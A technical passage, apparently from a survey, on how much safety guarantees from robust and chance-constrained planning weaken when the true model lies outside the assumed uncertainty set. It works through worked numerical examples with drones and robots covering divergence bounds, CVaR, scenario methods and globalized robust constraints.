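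When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it estimates them from observed frequencies and uses them to predict the risk over the next H* steps. If the estimates are within a total variation distance of ε′/H* of the true probabilities for every state and action, the predicted risk is wrong by at most ε′. The shield therefore allows an action only if the predicted risk is at least ε′ below the limit for that step.

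This margin requires a great deal of data. Suppose the operator allows a risk of 0.01 over 100 steps, or 0.0001 per step, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead and keeps half of each step's limit as its margin. Then ε′ is 0.00005, and the estimated probabilities must be within 0.0000025 of the true ones. The theorem requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows with (H*/ε′)² multiplied by the number of states and a logarithmic factor. Here (H*/ε′)² alone is 160 billion.

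Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on small tasks such as grid worlds and a simplified Pac-Man, with required safety probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.99. The shield met its target in almost all of them, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments. On four tasks they also compared a version that knows the true transition probabilities with another method given the same knowledge. In that comparison the shield exceeded its target on three tasks and reached 0.951 ± 0.009 against a target of 0.96 on the fourth. These results concern violations that happen once in 20 or 100 runs. They come from the last 100 episodes of training in each of ten repetitions, which is far too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

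The theorem also assumes that the agent will act in the same environment where it collected its data. If the environment later changes so that the estimates are off by 0.001 per step, the 20-step risk of an approved action can exceed the prediction by 0.02, which is 200 times the limit for the step.

### How much each distance allows

If the true and nominal models differ by 0.1 in total variation, the probability of a catastrophe can be up to 0.1 higher under the true model, however rare the catastrophe is under the nominal one. Other distances give more weight to an increase in the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe has probability q = 10⁻⁶ under the nominal model and p under the true one, and the distance between the two distributions over complete runs is 0.1. The largest possible p then depends on which distance is used.

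If the total variation distance between two models is 0.1, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 between them. A catastrophe with probability 0.000001 under one model can therefore have a probability as high as 0.100001 under the other.

The other bounds use the likelihood ratio L of a run, which is its true probability divided by its nominal probability. The average of L over runs of the nominal model is 1. The true catastrophe probability p is the same average with L set to zero for every run without a catastrophe.

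The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the nominal one is the average of log L over runs of the true model. Merging all runs into two groups, those with a catastrophe and those without, cannot increase it, because of Jensen's inequality for convex functions. That leaves a condition on p alone:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.1

The largest p that satisfies the constraint is about 0.012. The bound is weak because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio of p to the nominal probability. When p is 12,000 times the nominal probability, that logarithm is only 9.4, and it is multiplied by the small probability p. Even if the nominal probability were one in a trillion, the bound would fall only to 0.0047.

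The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. The confidence sets of Lu and Yi, built from observed frequencies, use a divergence averaged over the estimated distribution instead of the candidate true distribution. A divergence of 0.1 in that direction allows a catastrophe probability of 0.095, which is hardly better than the bound from total variation.

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of L² over runs of the nominal model. Squaring gives large ratios much more weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applying it to L and an indicator that is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise gives:

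p ≤ √(q × average of L²) = √(0.000001 × e^0.1) ≈ 0.00105

Subtracting the averages first gives a tighter bound. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (L − 1)², equals e^0.1 − 1 here, or about 0.105. The same inequality then gives p − q ≤ √(q(1 − q) × 0.105), so p is at most about 0.0003. Atar and colleagues define the Rényi divergence with an extra factor that halves its value at order 2, so 0.1 in their paper corresponds to 0.2 here.

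The strictest of these assumptions limits L itself. If log L is at most 0.1 for every run, then no event is more than e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 times as probable as under the nominal model. This factor is the likelihood-ratio bound, M, so p ≤ Mq.

| Distance, set to 0.1 | Largest possible p | Multiple of the nominal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler, averaged over the true model | 0.012 | 12,000 |
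| Rényi of order 2, by Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.001 | 1,050 |
| Rényi of order 2, by chi-squared | 0.0003 | 325 |
| Largest log likelihood ratio | 0.0000011 | 1.1 |

Each of these limits except the Cauchy–Schwarz figure is attained by some true distribution, so a better proof could not tighten them using the distances alone.

A likelihood ratio close to 1 protects against rare catastrophes, and it protects the expected return as well. But a distance of 0.1 is a far stronger assumption in the last row than in the first. The loading dock where the robot had its accidents was 0.000095 away from the uncertainty set in total variation, but it was not close in likelihood ratio, because its hazard was 20 times the highest in the set.

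Testing can't easily establish a ratio bound either. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe probability is at most 1.1 in a million, an engineer needs about 2.7 million runs without a catastrophe. An engineer who can do that many runs has measured the risk directly and doesn't need the bound. In practice the bound has to come from knowledge of how failures happen. For example, if the hazard is proportional to the number of stones on a track, and a survey has counted the stones to within 10%, the hazard is also known to within 10%.

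### Between total variation and a strict ratio

The Rényi divergence is useful for the many ordinary modelling errors that have no finite ratio bound. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) builds ambiguity sets from it for this reason, and describes them as suited to uncertainty about the tail of a distribution.

Suppose that wind gusts follow a bell curve in the model, and a drone crashes if a gust exceeds the model's mean by 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of one in a million. The true mean is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.04, so the bound based on it allows a crash probability of 0.04 per gust. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit because it keeps growing with the strength of the gust.

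The Rényi divergence can have any order α, with higher orders giving large ratios still more weight. In general, with D_α as the divergence:

p ≤ (q × e^D_α)^((α − 1)/α)

For this shift in the wind, D_α is 0.005α. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019) choose the order α that gives the tightest bound. Here α is about 53, and the bound is 1.7 crashes per million gusts, compared with a true rate of 1.6.

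The method works well here because of the particular way the model is wrong. If the real gusts instead had twice the nominal variance, the true crash probability would be about 390 in a million, and the divergence would be infinite at order 2 and above, by the formula Atar and colleagues give for Gaussian distributions. Orders below 2 would still give bounds, but much looser ones.

Dupuis and colleagues also show that the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard statistical tool for bounding sensitivity, is far too loose for rare events. They measure sensitivity as the relative change in an event's probability per unit change in a parameter. In the gust example, this sensitivity is about 5 per standard deviation of shift in the mean. The Cramér–Rao bound is proportional to 1/√q, or about 1,000 here, while their own bound is 5.3. Their bound also covers every event of the same probability, so an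 engineer can identify harmless parameters without simulating each kind of crash separately.

### Small ratios multiply over a long run

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. If every transition may be up to 1.1 times as probable as the model predicts, a run of 100 steps may be up to 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as probable. A catastrophe with a nominal probability of one in a million then has a true probability of at most 0.0138.

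Whether the risk grows this much depends on how the catastrophe happens. The robot's accident takes a single unlucky step. If the hazard per step is 1.1 times its nominal value, the probability of an accident over 100 steps also rises by a factor of about 1.1, because the ratios for the uneventful steps are very slightly below 1.

Suppose a drone runs out of battery only if it meets a headwind on every one of 100 steps, and headwinds occur independently across steps. If the nominal chance of a headwind is 0.871 per step, the drone runs out of battery with probability one in a million. If the true chance is 0.958, which is 1.1 times the nominal chance, that probability rises to 0.0138, the largest value the bound allows.

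*Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) contains a shorter example of the same kind. In the Zeroconf protocol, a device joining a network picks an address and sends messages, called probes, to ask whether another device already uses it. In Su and Rosenblum's version, the device wrongly keeps an occupied address only if four probes in a row go unanswered. They assume that each probe has a 0.25 chance of going unanswered. If the chance is really 0.275, four unanswered probes in a row are 1.1^4, or about 1.46, times as likely.

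So a guarantee based on ratios must limit the ratio over the whole run. In the worst case, keeping that ratio to 1.1 over 100 steps requires a ratio of about 1.001 at each step.

### Transitions that the planner thought impossible

All the bounds that depend on L fail if the planner gave probability zero to something that can happen, because the likelihood ratio is then infinite and no M exists. Under Atar and colleagues' definitions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is also infinite in this case, as is the Rényi divergence of every order above 1. Only the additive bound, which uses total variation distance, remains finite.

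Models often give zero probability to events that can happen. A simulator without rain gives zero probability to a skid on a wet floor, whatever its parameter values. Some analyses of small model errors exclude this case. Su and Rosenblum, for example, calculate how much the probability of reaching a given state changes when the transition probabilities change slightly, but they vary only the nonzero ones.

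If the planner gives every conceivable transition some tiny probability, the ratio is finite but can be too large to be useful. For example, if the planner assigns a skid a probability of one in a billion and the true probability is one in 10,000, the ratio is 100,000. To get a good bound, the planner has to give the skid roughly the right probability, which requires someone to anticipate it.

### The average of the worst runs

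A planner can guard against all models whose likelihood ratio to its own model is bounded, without listing them. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a cost at level α is roughly the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. It equals the ordinary expected cost at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α approaches 0. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, show that CVaR at level 1/M under the planner's model equals the highest expected cost under any model whose likelihood ratio to the planner's model, for a complete run, is at most M.

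In the proof, an adversary reweights the runs of the nominal model to raise the expected cost. The adversary may multiply the probability of each run by any factor from 0 to M, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. To raise the expected cost the most, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the costliest runs by M until they sum to 1 and gives every other run a probability of zero. The expected cost is then the average cost of the worst 1/M of runs.

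The earlier policy, which costs 1,000 on one run in 1,000 and nothing on the rest, has an expected cost of 1. Its CVaR at level 0.1, the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, is 10, because that tenth contains all the costly runs. Its expected cost would also be 10 if the costly runs became ten times as likely.

For a catastrophe with a loss of 1 and nominal probability q, the CVaR at level 1/M is min(Mq, 1). Keeping the CVaR below δ is therefore equivalent to keeping q below δ/M.

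Chow and colleagues' adversary has one budget for changing probabilities over the whole run, so it can't choose the worst allowed transition probabilities at every step, as it can with a rectangular uncertainty set. To plan against it, they add the current CVaR level to the state. If the level is 0.1, the adversary can still multiply probabilities by up to 10. If it doubles the probability of a transition and that transition occurs, the level rises to 0.2, and it can then multiply later probabilities by only up to 5.

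The equality may fail if the true transition probabilities depend only on the current state and time, because an adversary may need to vary the probabilities with the whole history to pick out the costliest runs. The highest expected cost may then be lower than the CVaR, but it cannot be higher, so a limit on CVaR is still safe. That limit does not protect against transitions to which the nominal model assigns zero probability, because M times zero is still zero.

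### Failure with no time limit

The additive bound grows with H, so it is uninformative for a machine that runs indefinitely. Like the long-run average cost of the breakable machine, the probability of eventual failure can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the model. This probability is 0 if the hazard is exactly zero and 1 if the hazard is one in a billion per step.

Discounting hides this jump. Suppose failure costs 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the hazard is one in a million per step. The expected discounted cost is then only about 0.0001. Under the older interpretation of the discount factor, this is the probability that the machine fails before a random stopping time, which comes after about 100 steps on average. But if the machine takes one step per second and nobody switches it off, it has a 70% chance of failing within two weeks.

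Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem in training their safe policy by applying the discount only after a violation, so that a late violation counts as much as an early one. But when their shield has to estimate the transition probabilities, it still estimates risk over only the next H* steps. They assume that any action whose eventual risk is too high also has too high a risk within those steps. They give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, which will hit it within a bounded time. The assumption doesn't suit hazards with a small, constant risk per step. At one in a million per step, the risk over 20 steps is 0.00002, which is within a limit of 0.0001 even though the machine is certain to fail eventually.

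If the machine can recover or finish its job, the result changes steeply but continuously with the model's probabilities instead of jumping. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) studies a two-state system that can represent a machine that breaks with probability a per step and, once broken, returns to work with probability b per step. In the long run, the machine is broken a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. With b = 0.001, this fraction is about 0.001 if a = 0.000001 and about 0.0099 if a is really 0.00001. An error of 0.000009 in a therefore changes the fraction by about 0.0089, almost a thousand times as much.

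Abbas and colleagues give a condition number of 1/(2(a + b)) for this system. Multiplying the error in the transition probabilities by this number gives a bound on the error in the long-run fractions. The number grows without limit as breakdowns and repairs both become rare. The same fraction a/(a + b) is also the probability of eventual failure for a machine that fails with probability a per step and safely completes its mission with probability b. When failure is rare, a guarantee with no time limit is therefore sensitive to small errors in a and b unless the machine is likely to finish soon.

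More refined comparisons of models do not remove the sensitivity. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an example of two states whose behaviour matches to within ε at every step, but whose probabilities of eventually reaching some goal differ by as much as an earlier bound permits.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Treating return and safety separately may seem artificial, because a large enough penalty for catastrophe in the reward would make the expected return drop as soon as catastrophes became more likely. A planner that protected its return would then also protect safety.

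This is correct for a very large penalty. The table shows the expected return for a robot that has 100 steps to complete, under three ways of scoring an accident.

| Score for an accident | Expected return, nominal model | Expected return, true model |
|---|---|---|
| No further reward | 99.995 | 99.50 |
| −1 for every step not completed | 99.99 | 98.99 |
| A single penalty of 100,000 | 90.0 | −895.6 |

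The danger is obvious with the single penalty. For a risk at the operator's limit of 0.001 to matter as much as the whole return of 100 units, the penalty for an accident must be 100 / 0.001 = 100,000 units.

When rewards have a fixed limit per step, a small increase in the probability of catastrophe can change the expected return only slightly. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the returns of any two 100-step runs differ by at most 200 units. An extra catastrophe probability of 0.001 can then change the expected return by at most 0.2 units, however the designer assigns rewards within that range. In the second row of the table, the robot receives the worst permitted reward for every step after an accident, and its return drops by only 1%.

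With the large penalty, the theorems also no longer guarantee that the loss of return is small. If each accident carries a penalty of 100,000, the error of 0.000095 per step can lower the expected return by about 950 units instead of 0.48. Return now tracks safety because it has become as sensitive to model error as the catastrophe probability.

The drop also does not appear in the returns an operator observes until there is an accident. As in the short trial at the loading dock, 100 full runs may well pass without an accident, and the average return is then 100 under all three scoring rules.

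The penalty may also come from the wrong model. Rabiei and colleagues train their drone on the reward r − λc, where c is 1 whenever the drone is outside the safe region. The training algorithm raises λ when the average measured c is above the risk limit and lowers it when the average is below. In a simulator with no dangerous transitions, the measured c is always zero. With their settings (a starting λ of 1, a step size of 0.02 and a risk limit of 0.025), λ would then fall by 0.0005 at each update and reach zero after 2,000 updates, removing the penalty for leaving the safe region.

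## Calculations for chance-constrained control

For a machine that moves through space, a chance constraint usually becomes a safety margin. If a drone must avoid a wall with probability 0.95, the planner calculates how far the wind might push it off course and keeps the planned path at least that far from the wall. If the real wind is stronger than any in the ambiguity set, the margin is too small. The resulting risk depends heavily on how the planner calculated the margin. With margins based on the normal distribution, a standard deviation 20% above the largest in the set raises a 5% risk to 8.5% and a one-in-a-million risk to about 37 in a million.

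### From a risk level to a margin

Mark and Liu use model predictive control, in which a planner computes a path for the next several steps, carries out the first step and plans again. They split the machine's position into a planned position and an error. A feedback rule steers the machine back towards the plan, so the error depends on the disturbances and the feedback rule but not on the plan. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance a region that contains the error with the required probability under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The planner shrinks the permitted area by the size of that region and keeps the planned position inside what remains.

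Suppose the wind pushes a drone towards or away from a wall at each step, by a random distance with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4.4 centimetres. The feedback removes a tenth of the drone's position error before each new push. The variance v of this error converges to the solution of 0.81v + 4.4² = v, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres.

If the pushes follow a normal distribution, so does the error. It exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction with probability 5%, and 4.75 standard deviations with probability one in a million. The planned path must therefore stay 16 centimetres from the wall for a risk level of 5% per step, or 48 centimetres for one in a million.

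When the shape of the distribution is unknown, a planner can use a moment-based ambiguity set, which contains every distribution with a given mean and a variance up to some limit. *Recursively Feasible Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Additive Disturbances* (Mark and Liu, 2022) uses the margin for such a set, which is √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations.

To derive the formula, let X be the error and k the margin, both in standard deviations. For any t ≥ 0, (X + t)² is at least (k + t)² whenever X is at least k. The average of (X + t)² is 1 + t², so the probability that X reaches k is at most (1 + t²)/(k + t)². Choosing t = 1/k gives the smallest bound, 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for k gives the margin.

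For a risk level of 5%, the margin is 4.36 standard deviations, or 44 centimetres. For a risk level of one in a million, it is 1,000 standard deviations, so the drone must stay 100 metres from the wall. The margin is this large because the set includes a distribution that also has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but in which the wind throws the drone 100 metres once in a million steps and barely moves it otherwise.

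### When the standard deviation is 20% too high

Suppose the true standard deviation of the error is 12 centimetres, but the largest in the ambiguity set is 10. A margin set to k standard deviations using the 10-centimetre value is then only k/1.2 true standard deviations.

| Type of margin | Planned risk | Margin, in planned standard deviations | Risk when the true standard deviation is 20% higher |
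|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 5% | 1.645 | 8.5% |
| Normal distribution | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 37 in a million |
| Any distribution | 5% | 4.36 | at most 7.0% |
| Any distribution | 1 in a million | 1,000 | at most 1.44 in a million |

In the first two rows, the true distribution is also normal. Its tail probability falls roughly as e^(−k²/2), so dividing k by 1.2 increases it by a much larger factor when k is large. The moment-based bound falls only as 1/k², so the same error multiplies it by about 1.4 at both risk levels.

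The damage when the true model lies outside the set therefore depends on the set's shape as well as on the model's distance from it. In all four rows the true standard deviation is 20% higher than assumed, but the moment-based set already contained distributions with very heavy tails, and its margin allows for them. This protection requires a margin about 200 times as large when the allowed violation probability is one in a million.

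The assumed shape of the distribution can also be wrong. If the variance is correct but the error has heavier tails, as in Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the margin of 4.75 standard deviations calculated for a normal distribution leaves a risk of about 830 in a million. For the worst distribution with that variance, the risk is 4.2%.

Yang (2017), in *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, simulated a similar failure with a cooling system that had to keep a temperature between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes with probability at least 95%. A controller designed for a bell-shaped disturbance with half the true variance broke the limits in 1,365 of 10,000 runs. Another, designed for a moment-based set of distributions that contained the true one, broke them in 5 runs.

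In Mark and Liu's 2022 simulations, a controller with a moment-based margin was required to respect a limit with at least 70% probability. It did so in at least 86% of ordinary runs. When one disturbance had six times the assumed variance, the rate fell to 68.76%, but versions that replanned more often from the measured position kept it between 73% and 75%. Even this large an error put the rate at most 1.24 percentage points below the target, though results for a 70% target don't show how well the method prevents rare failures.

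A planner can also guard against every disturbance within a fixed range, without using probabilities. In a linear system, where effects add and scale in proportion, disturbances 20% larger than planned produce errors at most 20% larger. With a margin of 48 centimetres, the drone would then overshoot by at most 10 centimetres, but it might do so often. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this scaling to correct a range that is too small. Globalized robust constraints build this kind of proportional limit into the requirement.

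### Errors that build up over time

A small error in the mean can do more harm than a larger error in the standard deviation, because it pushes the system in the same direction at every step. Suppose a steady wind adds 1 centimetre to each push. The feedback removes a tenth of the position error per step, so the drone's average position shifts by 10 centimetres, or one standard deviation. With margins based on a normal distribution, the 5% risk becomes 26%, and the one-in-a-million risk becomes 87 in a million.

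In *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026) calculate how such errors accumulate and add ρ/√δ to the moment-based margin, where δ is the risk level. In one dimension, ρ is a bound on √(a² + b²), where a is the error in the position's mean and b the error in its standard deviation. For the steady wind, ρ is 10 centimetres. The extra margin is then 45 centimetres at a risk level of 5% and 100 metres at one in a million, which roughly doubles the margin in both cases.

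In a simulated test, a drone flew into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushed it towards both. A controller designed as if the nominal mean and variance were correct exceeded the risk limit in some cases, while the proposed controller stayed below it in all of them.

Sun and colleagues note that their guarantee requires disturbances at different steps to be independent. If gusts persist, so that successive pushes have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically over longer gaps, the standard deviation of the drone's error rises from 10 to 31 centimetres. With the 48-centimetre margin, the risk then rises from one in a million to about 6%. With the 100-metre margin, it would still be at most about 10 in a million. Each push on its own still has the assumed normal distribution, so an engineer who checked only a histogram of the individual pushes would find nothing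 wrong.

### A stricter limit on the nominal model

A planner can also keep its nominal model and impose a stricter risk level on it, called the perturbed risk level. This is the largest probability of constraint violation under the nominal model that guarantees a violation probability of at most δ under every distribution in the ambiguity set. If the set limits the likelihood ratio to M, the perturbed risk level is δ/M. If it limits total variation distance to t, the perturbed risk level is δ − t, or zero if t is larger than δ.

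In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) compared five distances on a set of 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they chose the nominal distribution that gave the smallest ambiguity set containing all 25. They then calculated the perturbed risk level for a target of 1%. The Hellinger distance in the table compares the square roots of the probabilities.

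| Distance | Size of the smallest set | Perturbed risk level for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.19 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0 |

The planner has to halve the risk level with a likelihood-ratio set. With total variation, no positive risk level is strict enough, because the distance of 0.24 is far above the 1% target. A plan would have to be safe for every disturbance the nominal model allows, which is impossible if the disturbance is normally distributed and has an effect, because it then has no upper limit.

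The advantage of the likelihood ratio also grows as the target δ shrinks. In this example, the perturbed risk level is always δ/2.05 with the likelihood ratio, but falls roughly in proportion to δ² with chi-squared. At a target of one in a million, the chi-squared set requires a nominal risk of about 3 in a trillion.

But these risk levels apply to different nominal distributions. A likelihood-ratio set of normal distributions needs a nominal distribution at least as wide as its widest member, or the ratio grows without bound in the tails. Heinlein and colleagues use a nominal standard deviation of 2.03 for the likelihood-ratio set and 1.75 for the chi-squared set. The machine would have to tolerate disturbances up to 5.4 units above zero with the likelihood-ratio set and about 6 with the chi-squared set, so a sixteenfold difference in risk level changes this limit by about 12%.

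The nominal distribution must be widened before the planner relies on it. If the nominal standard deviation is 10 centimetres and the true one is 12, no finite M exists, and dividing the risk level by any number gives no guarantee.

### Why Wasserstein distance is not enough

A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit the probability of a violation. Suppose a drone always passes 1 millimetre from a wall under the nominal model. If its true path is 1 millimetre closer, the Wasserstein distance is only 1 millimetre, but the drone touches the wall every time.

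A bound is possible if the nominal model also keeps the drone some distance r from the wall. Let A be the set of bad outcomes, P* the true distribution, P′ the nominal one and W the Wasserstein distance between them. A lemma by Yan, Parise and Bitar (2022), in *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments*, implies:

P*(A) ≤ P′(A enlarged by r) + W/r

The enlarged set contains every outcome within a distance r of A. To prove the inequality, we pair each true outcome with a nominal one so that the average distance between them is W. If the true outcome is bad, the nominal outcome paired with it is either within r of it, and so in the enlarged set, or more than r away. By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds r with probability at most W/r.

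In the earlier example, a gust pushed a drone 10 centimetres with probability 0.1 in the model and 11 centimetres in reality, so W was 0.1 centimetres. Suppose the nominal model never brings the drone within r of the wall. The inequality then guarantees a risk of at most 5% if r is 2 centimetres, but a guarantee of one in a million requires r to be 1 kilometre. The margin must be this large because a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 centimetres allows a one-in-a-million chance that the wind carries the drone an extra kilometre. Here an extra centimetre of margin would be enough, since no outcome moves further than that, but a planner can't infer this from W alone.

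Giving more weight to long moves helps. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) does this by defining its ambiguity set with the 2-Wasserstein distance, the square root of the average squared distance moved. The last term of the inequality then becomes (W₂/r)². For the same gust, W₂ is 0.32 centimetres, and the required distances are 1.4 centimetres and 3.2 metres.

These margins, like the moment-based ones, are large but robust to moderate errors. If the true Wasserstein distance is 20% larger than the planner assumed, W/r rises by 20%, whether the target was 5% or one in a million.

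### The price of confidence in a data-driven set

A data-driven set has probability β of missing the true distribution by chance. Reducing β requires a larger set and therefore a larger margin, even if the risk level δ inside the set stays the same.

Mark and Liu (2022) multiply the estimated covariance by a factor chosen so that the result is too small with probability at most β. They assume a known mean of zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For two disturbances and β = 0.05, the method needs at least 516 samples. By their formula, the factor is about 200 with 520 samples, 5 with 800 samples and 1.07 with 100,000 samples. The margin grows with the square root of the factor, so at these sample sizes it is about 14, 2.2 and 1.04 times the margin for a known covariance.

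A set built from little data can protect against a change in the environment by accident. If the estimate is about right, the 95% confidence set built from 520 samples still contains the true distribution after the variance of the wind rises tenfold. The 95% confidence set built from 100,000 samples no longer contains it after a rise of 8%.

Other methods skip the ambiguity set and plan directly with samples. In the scenario approach, a planner draws N samples of the disturbance and finds the best plan that stays within the limits for all of them. For a convex problem in which at most d samples determine the solution, the probability of drawing samples that give a plan with a risk above δ is at most:

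β = the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of (N choose i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N − i)

With N = 1,000, d = 2 and δ = 0.01, β is about 0.0005. More complicated plans need more data. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues (2025) schedule energy storage in the batteries of parked electric cars. In their bound, d is twice the number of time steps, so an hourly plan for one day has d = 48. A 5% risk with 95% confidence then requires about 1,200 samples. If each sample is one day of arrivals and departures, collecting them takes more than three years, and drivers' habits may well change in that time.

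Rare events require far more samples. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that any method based on independent samples needs on the order of 1/ν samples to detect a violation rate of ν. With d = 2, the scenario approach needs about 4.7 million samples to certify a risk of one in a million with 95% confidence.

### Samples from a changed environment

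Samples often come from simulators, and the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that simulators always differ from reality. How much a sample-based guarantee weakens depends on how the planner measures that difference.

If the likelihood ratio between the true and sampled distributions is at most M, the planner can replace δ with δ/M in the formula for β. For M = 4, the same 1,000 samples certify a risk of 1% with β = 0.29 instead of β = 0.0005. Returning to β = 0.0005 takes about 4,000 samples.

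Heinlein and colleagues tested this rule with a simulated object whose position and velocity had to stay within limits. Their controller planned two steps ahead, using 1,000 disturbances drawn evenly from a square. The real disturbances came only from the square's four corners, where they were four times as likely as the planner assumed. They repeated the planning 800 times with fresh samples and ran each plan on 40,000 simulated trajectories. The theory limits the average risk to about 0.002 for the sampled distribution and 0.008 for the real one. The measured risks were slightly below these limits, so the rule was only slightly conservative. The true distribution was inside the uncertainty set, so the test does not show what happens when it lies outside.

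If the planner knows only the total variation distance, the loss is additive again. Conformal prediction uses past runs to choose a threshold that a new run will exceed with probability at most α. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of ρ in total variation raises this limit to α + ρ. For the guarantee to hold with a stated confidence for one particular set of past runs, the limit needs another added term. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, that term is about 0.014, which is already too large to guarantee a probability of one in a million.

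*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot decline to act when every available action looks too risky. In tests with a 5% limit on violations, the median violation rate rose gradually as noise exceeded the range used for calibration, reaching 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. These increases are similar in size to the rise from 5% to 8.5% in the drone example, where the same error multiplied the one-in-a-million risk by 37. A gradual rise at a 5% limit is therefore no evidence that the risk of rare events would also rise gradually.

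Yan and colleagues consider an environment that drifts while the planner collects data. They assume a known limit on how far the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, over any given number of periods. The planner draws a ball around each sample, with a larger radius for older samples, and looks for a plan that is safe everywhere in most or all of the balls.

Suppose the distribution of a drone's position can drift by 0.1 centimetres a day. The planner chooses among 1,000 candidate plans at 99.9% confidence, and the chosen plan must be safe throughout the ball around each sample. Half of the risk level is reserved for drift and half for sampling. For a risk level of 5%, Yan and colleagues' theorem requires 546 samples, and the ball around a 30-day-old sample has a radius of 1.2 metres. For a risk level of one in a million, the theorem requires about 28 million samples, and that radius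 grows to 60 kilometres.

Half of the risk is reserved for drift. If the environment drifts 20% faster than the budget allows, only that half grows, so the guaranteed bound rises by 10% at either risk level. For rare catastrophes, however, balls of this size leave the planner with almost no acceptable plans.

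## Guarantees designed to weaken gradually

Some planning methods specify in advance how far a limit may be exceeded when the true model lies outside the uncertainty set. The planner can choose how quickly the guarantee weakens as the true model gets further from the set, which works well for average costs. But for a catastrophe, the permitted excess can easily be several times the original limit. Other methods count violations and become more cautious in response. They need less knowledge of the true model, but they react only after a violation has occurred.

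### A limit that loosens with distance

An ordinary robust constraint gives no guarantee outside its uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues developed an alternative called the globalized robust counterpart, which *Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* (2017) extends to a wide class of nonlinear constraints. It uses an inner set of models that the planner considers normal and a larger outer set of models that are physically possible. For an expected cost with budget d, the requirement is:

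expected cost under P ≤ d + κ × (distance from P to the inner set), for every P in the outer set

If P is in the inner set, the distance is zero and the cost must stay within d. Elsewhere in the outer set, the cost may exceed d by at most κ times the distance. The planner chooses κ, and setting it to 0 keeps the limit at d throughout the outer set.

The original version concerned uncertain parameters. Ding, Huang and Wang (2020), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework*, extend it to sets of probability distributions:

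E_P[g(x, ξ)] ≤ the smallest value of H(P, P′) over all P′ in the inner set, for every P in the outer set

Here g(x, ξ) is the amount by which decision x exceeds its limit when the random outcome is ξ. H sets the permitted excess, and is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To make the problem solvable, Ding and colleagues let H depend only on means and covariances. A distribution whose mean and covariance are in the normal range is therefore permitted no excess, however heavy its tails are.

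Ghosh, Sharma and Shukla (2019), in *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games*, apply the idea to transition probabilities. They model an attacker and an intrusion detector on a wireless sensor network, where the detection rate is uncertain. They object that an earlier robust version of this game ignored values slightly outside its uncertainty set. Their version lets the players' payoffs degrade by a controlled amount for such values.

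Suppose a robot earns one unit per delivery and may damage at most one parcel a day on average. The chance of damage is normally at most 0.01 per delivery but could be as high as 0.05. For a single delivery, the total variation distance from a damage chance z to the inner set is z − 0.01. With κ = 50, a robot that makes x deliveries a day must satisfy xz ≤ 1 + 50(z − 0.01) for every z from 0.01 to 0.05. The strictest case is z = 0.05, which gives 0.05x ≤ 3 and allows at most 60 deliveries a day.

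| Requirement | Deliveries per day | Parcels damaged if z = 0.01 | Parcels damaged if z = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full limit in the inner set only | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Globalized, κ = 50 | 60 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Full limit in the outer set | 20 | 0.2 | 1 |

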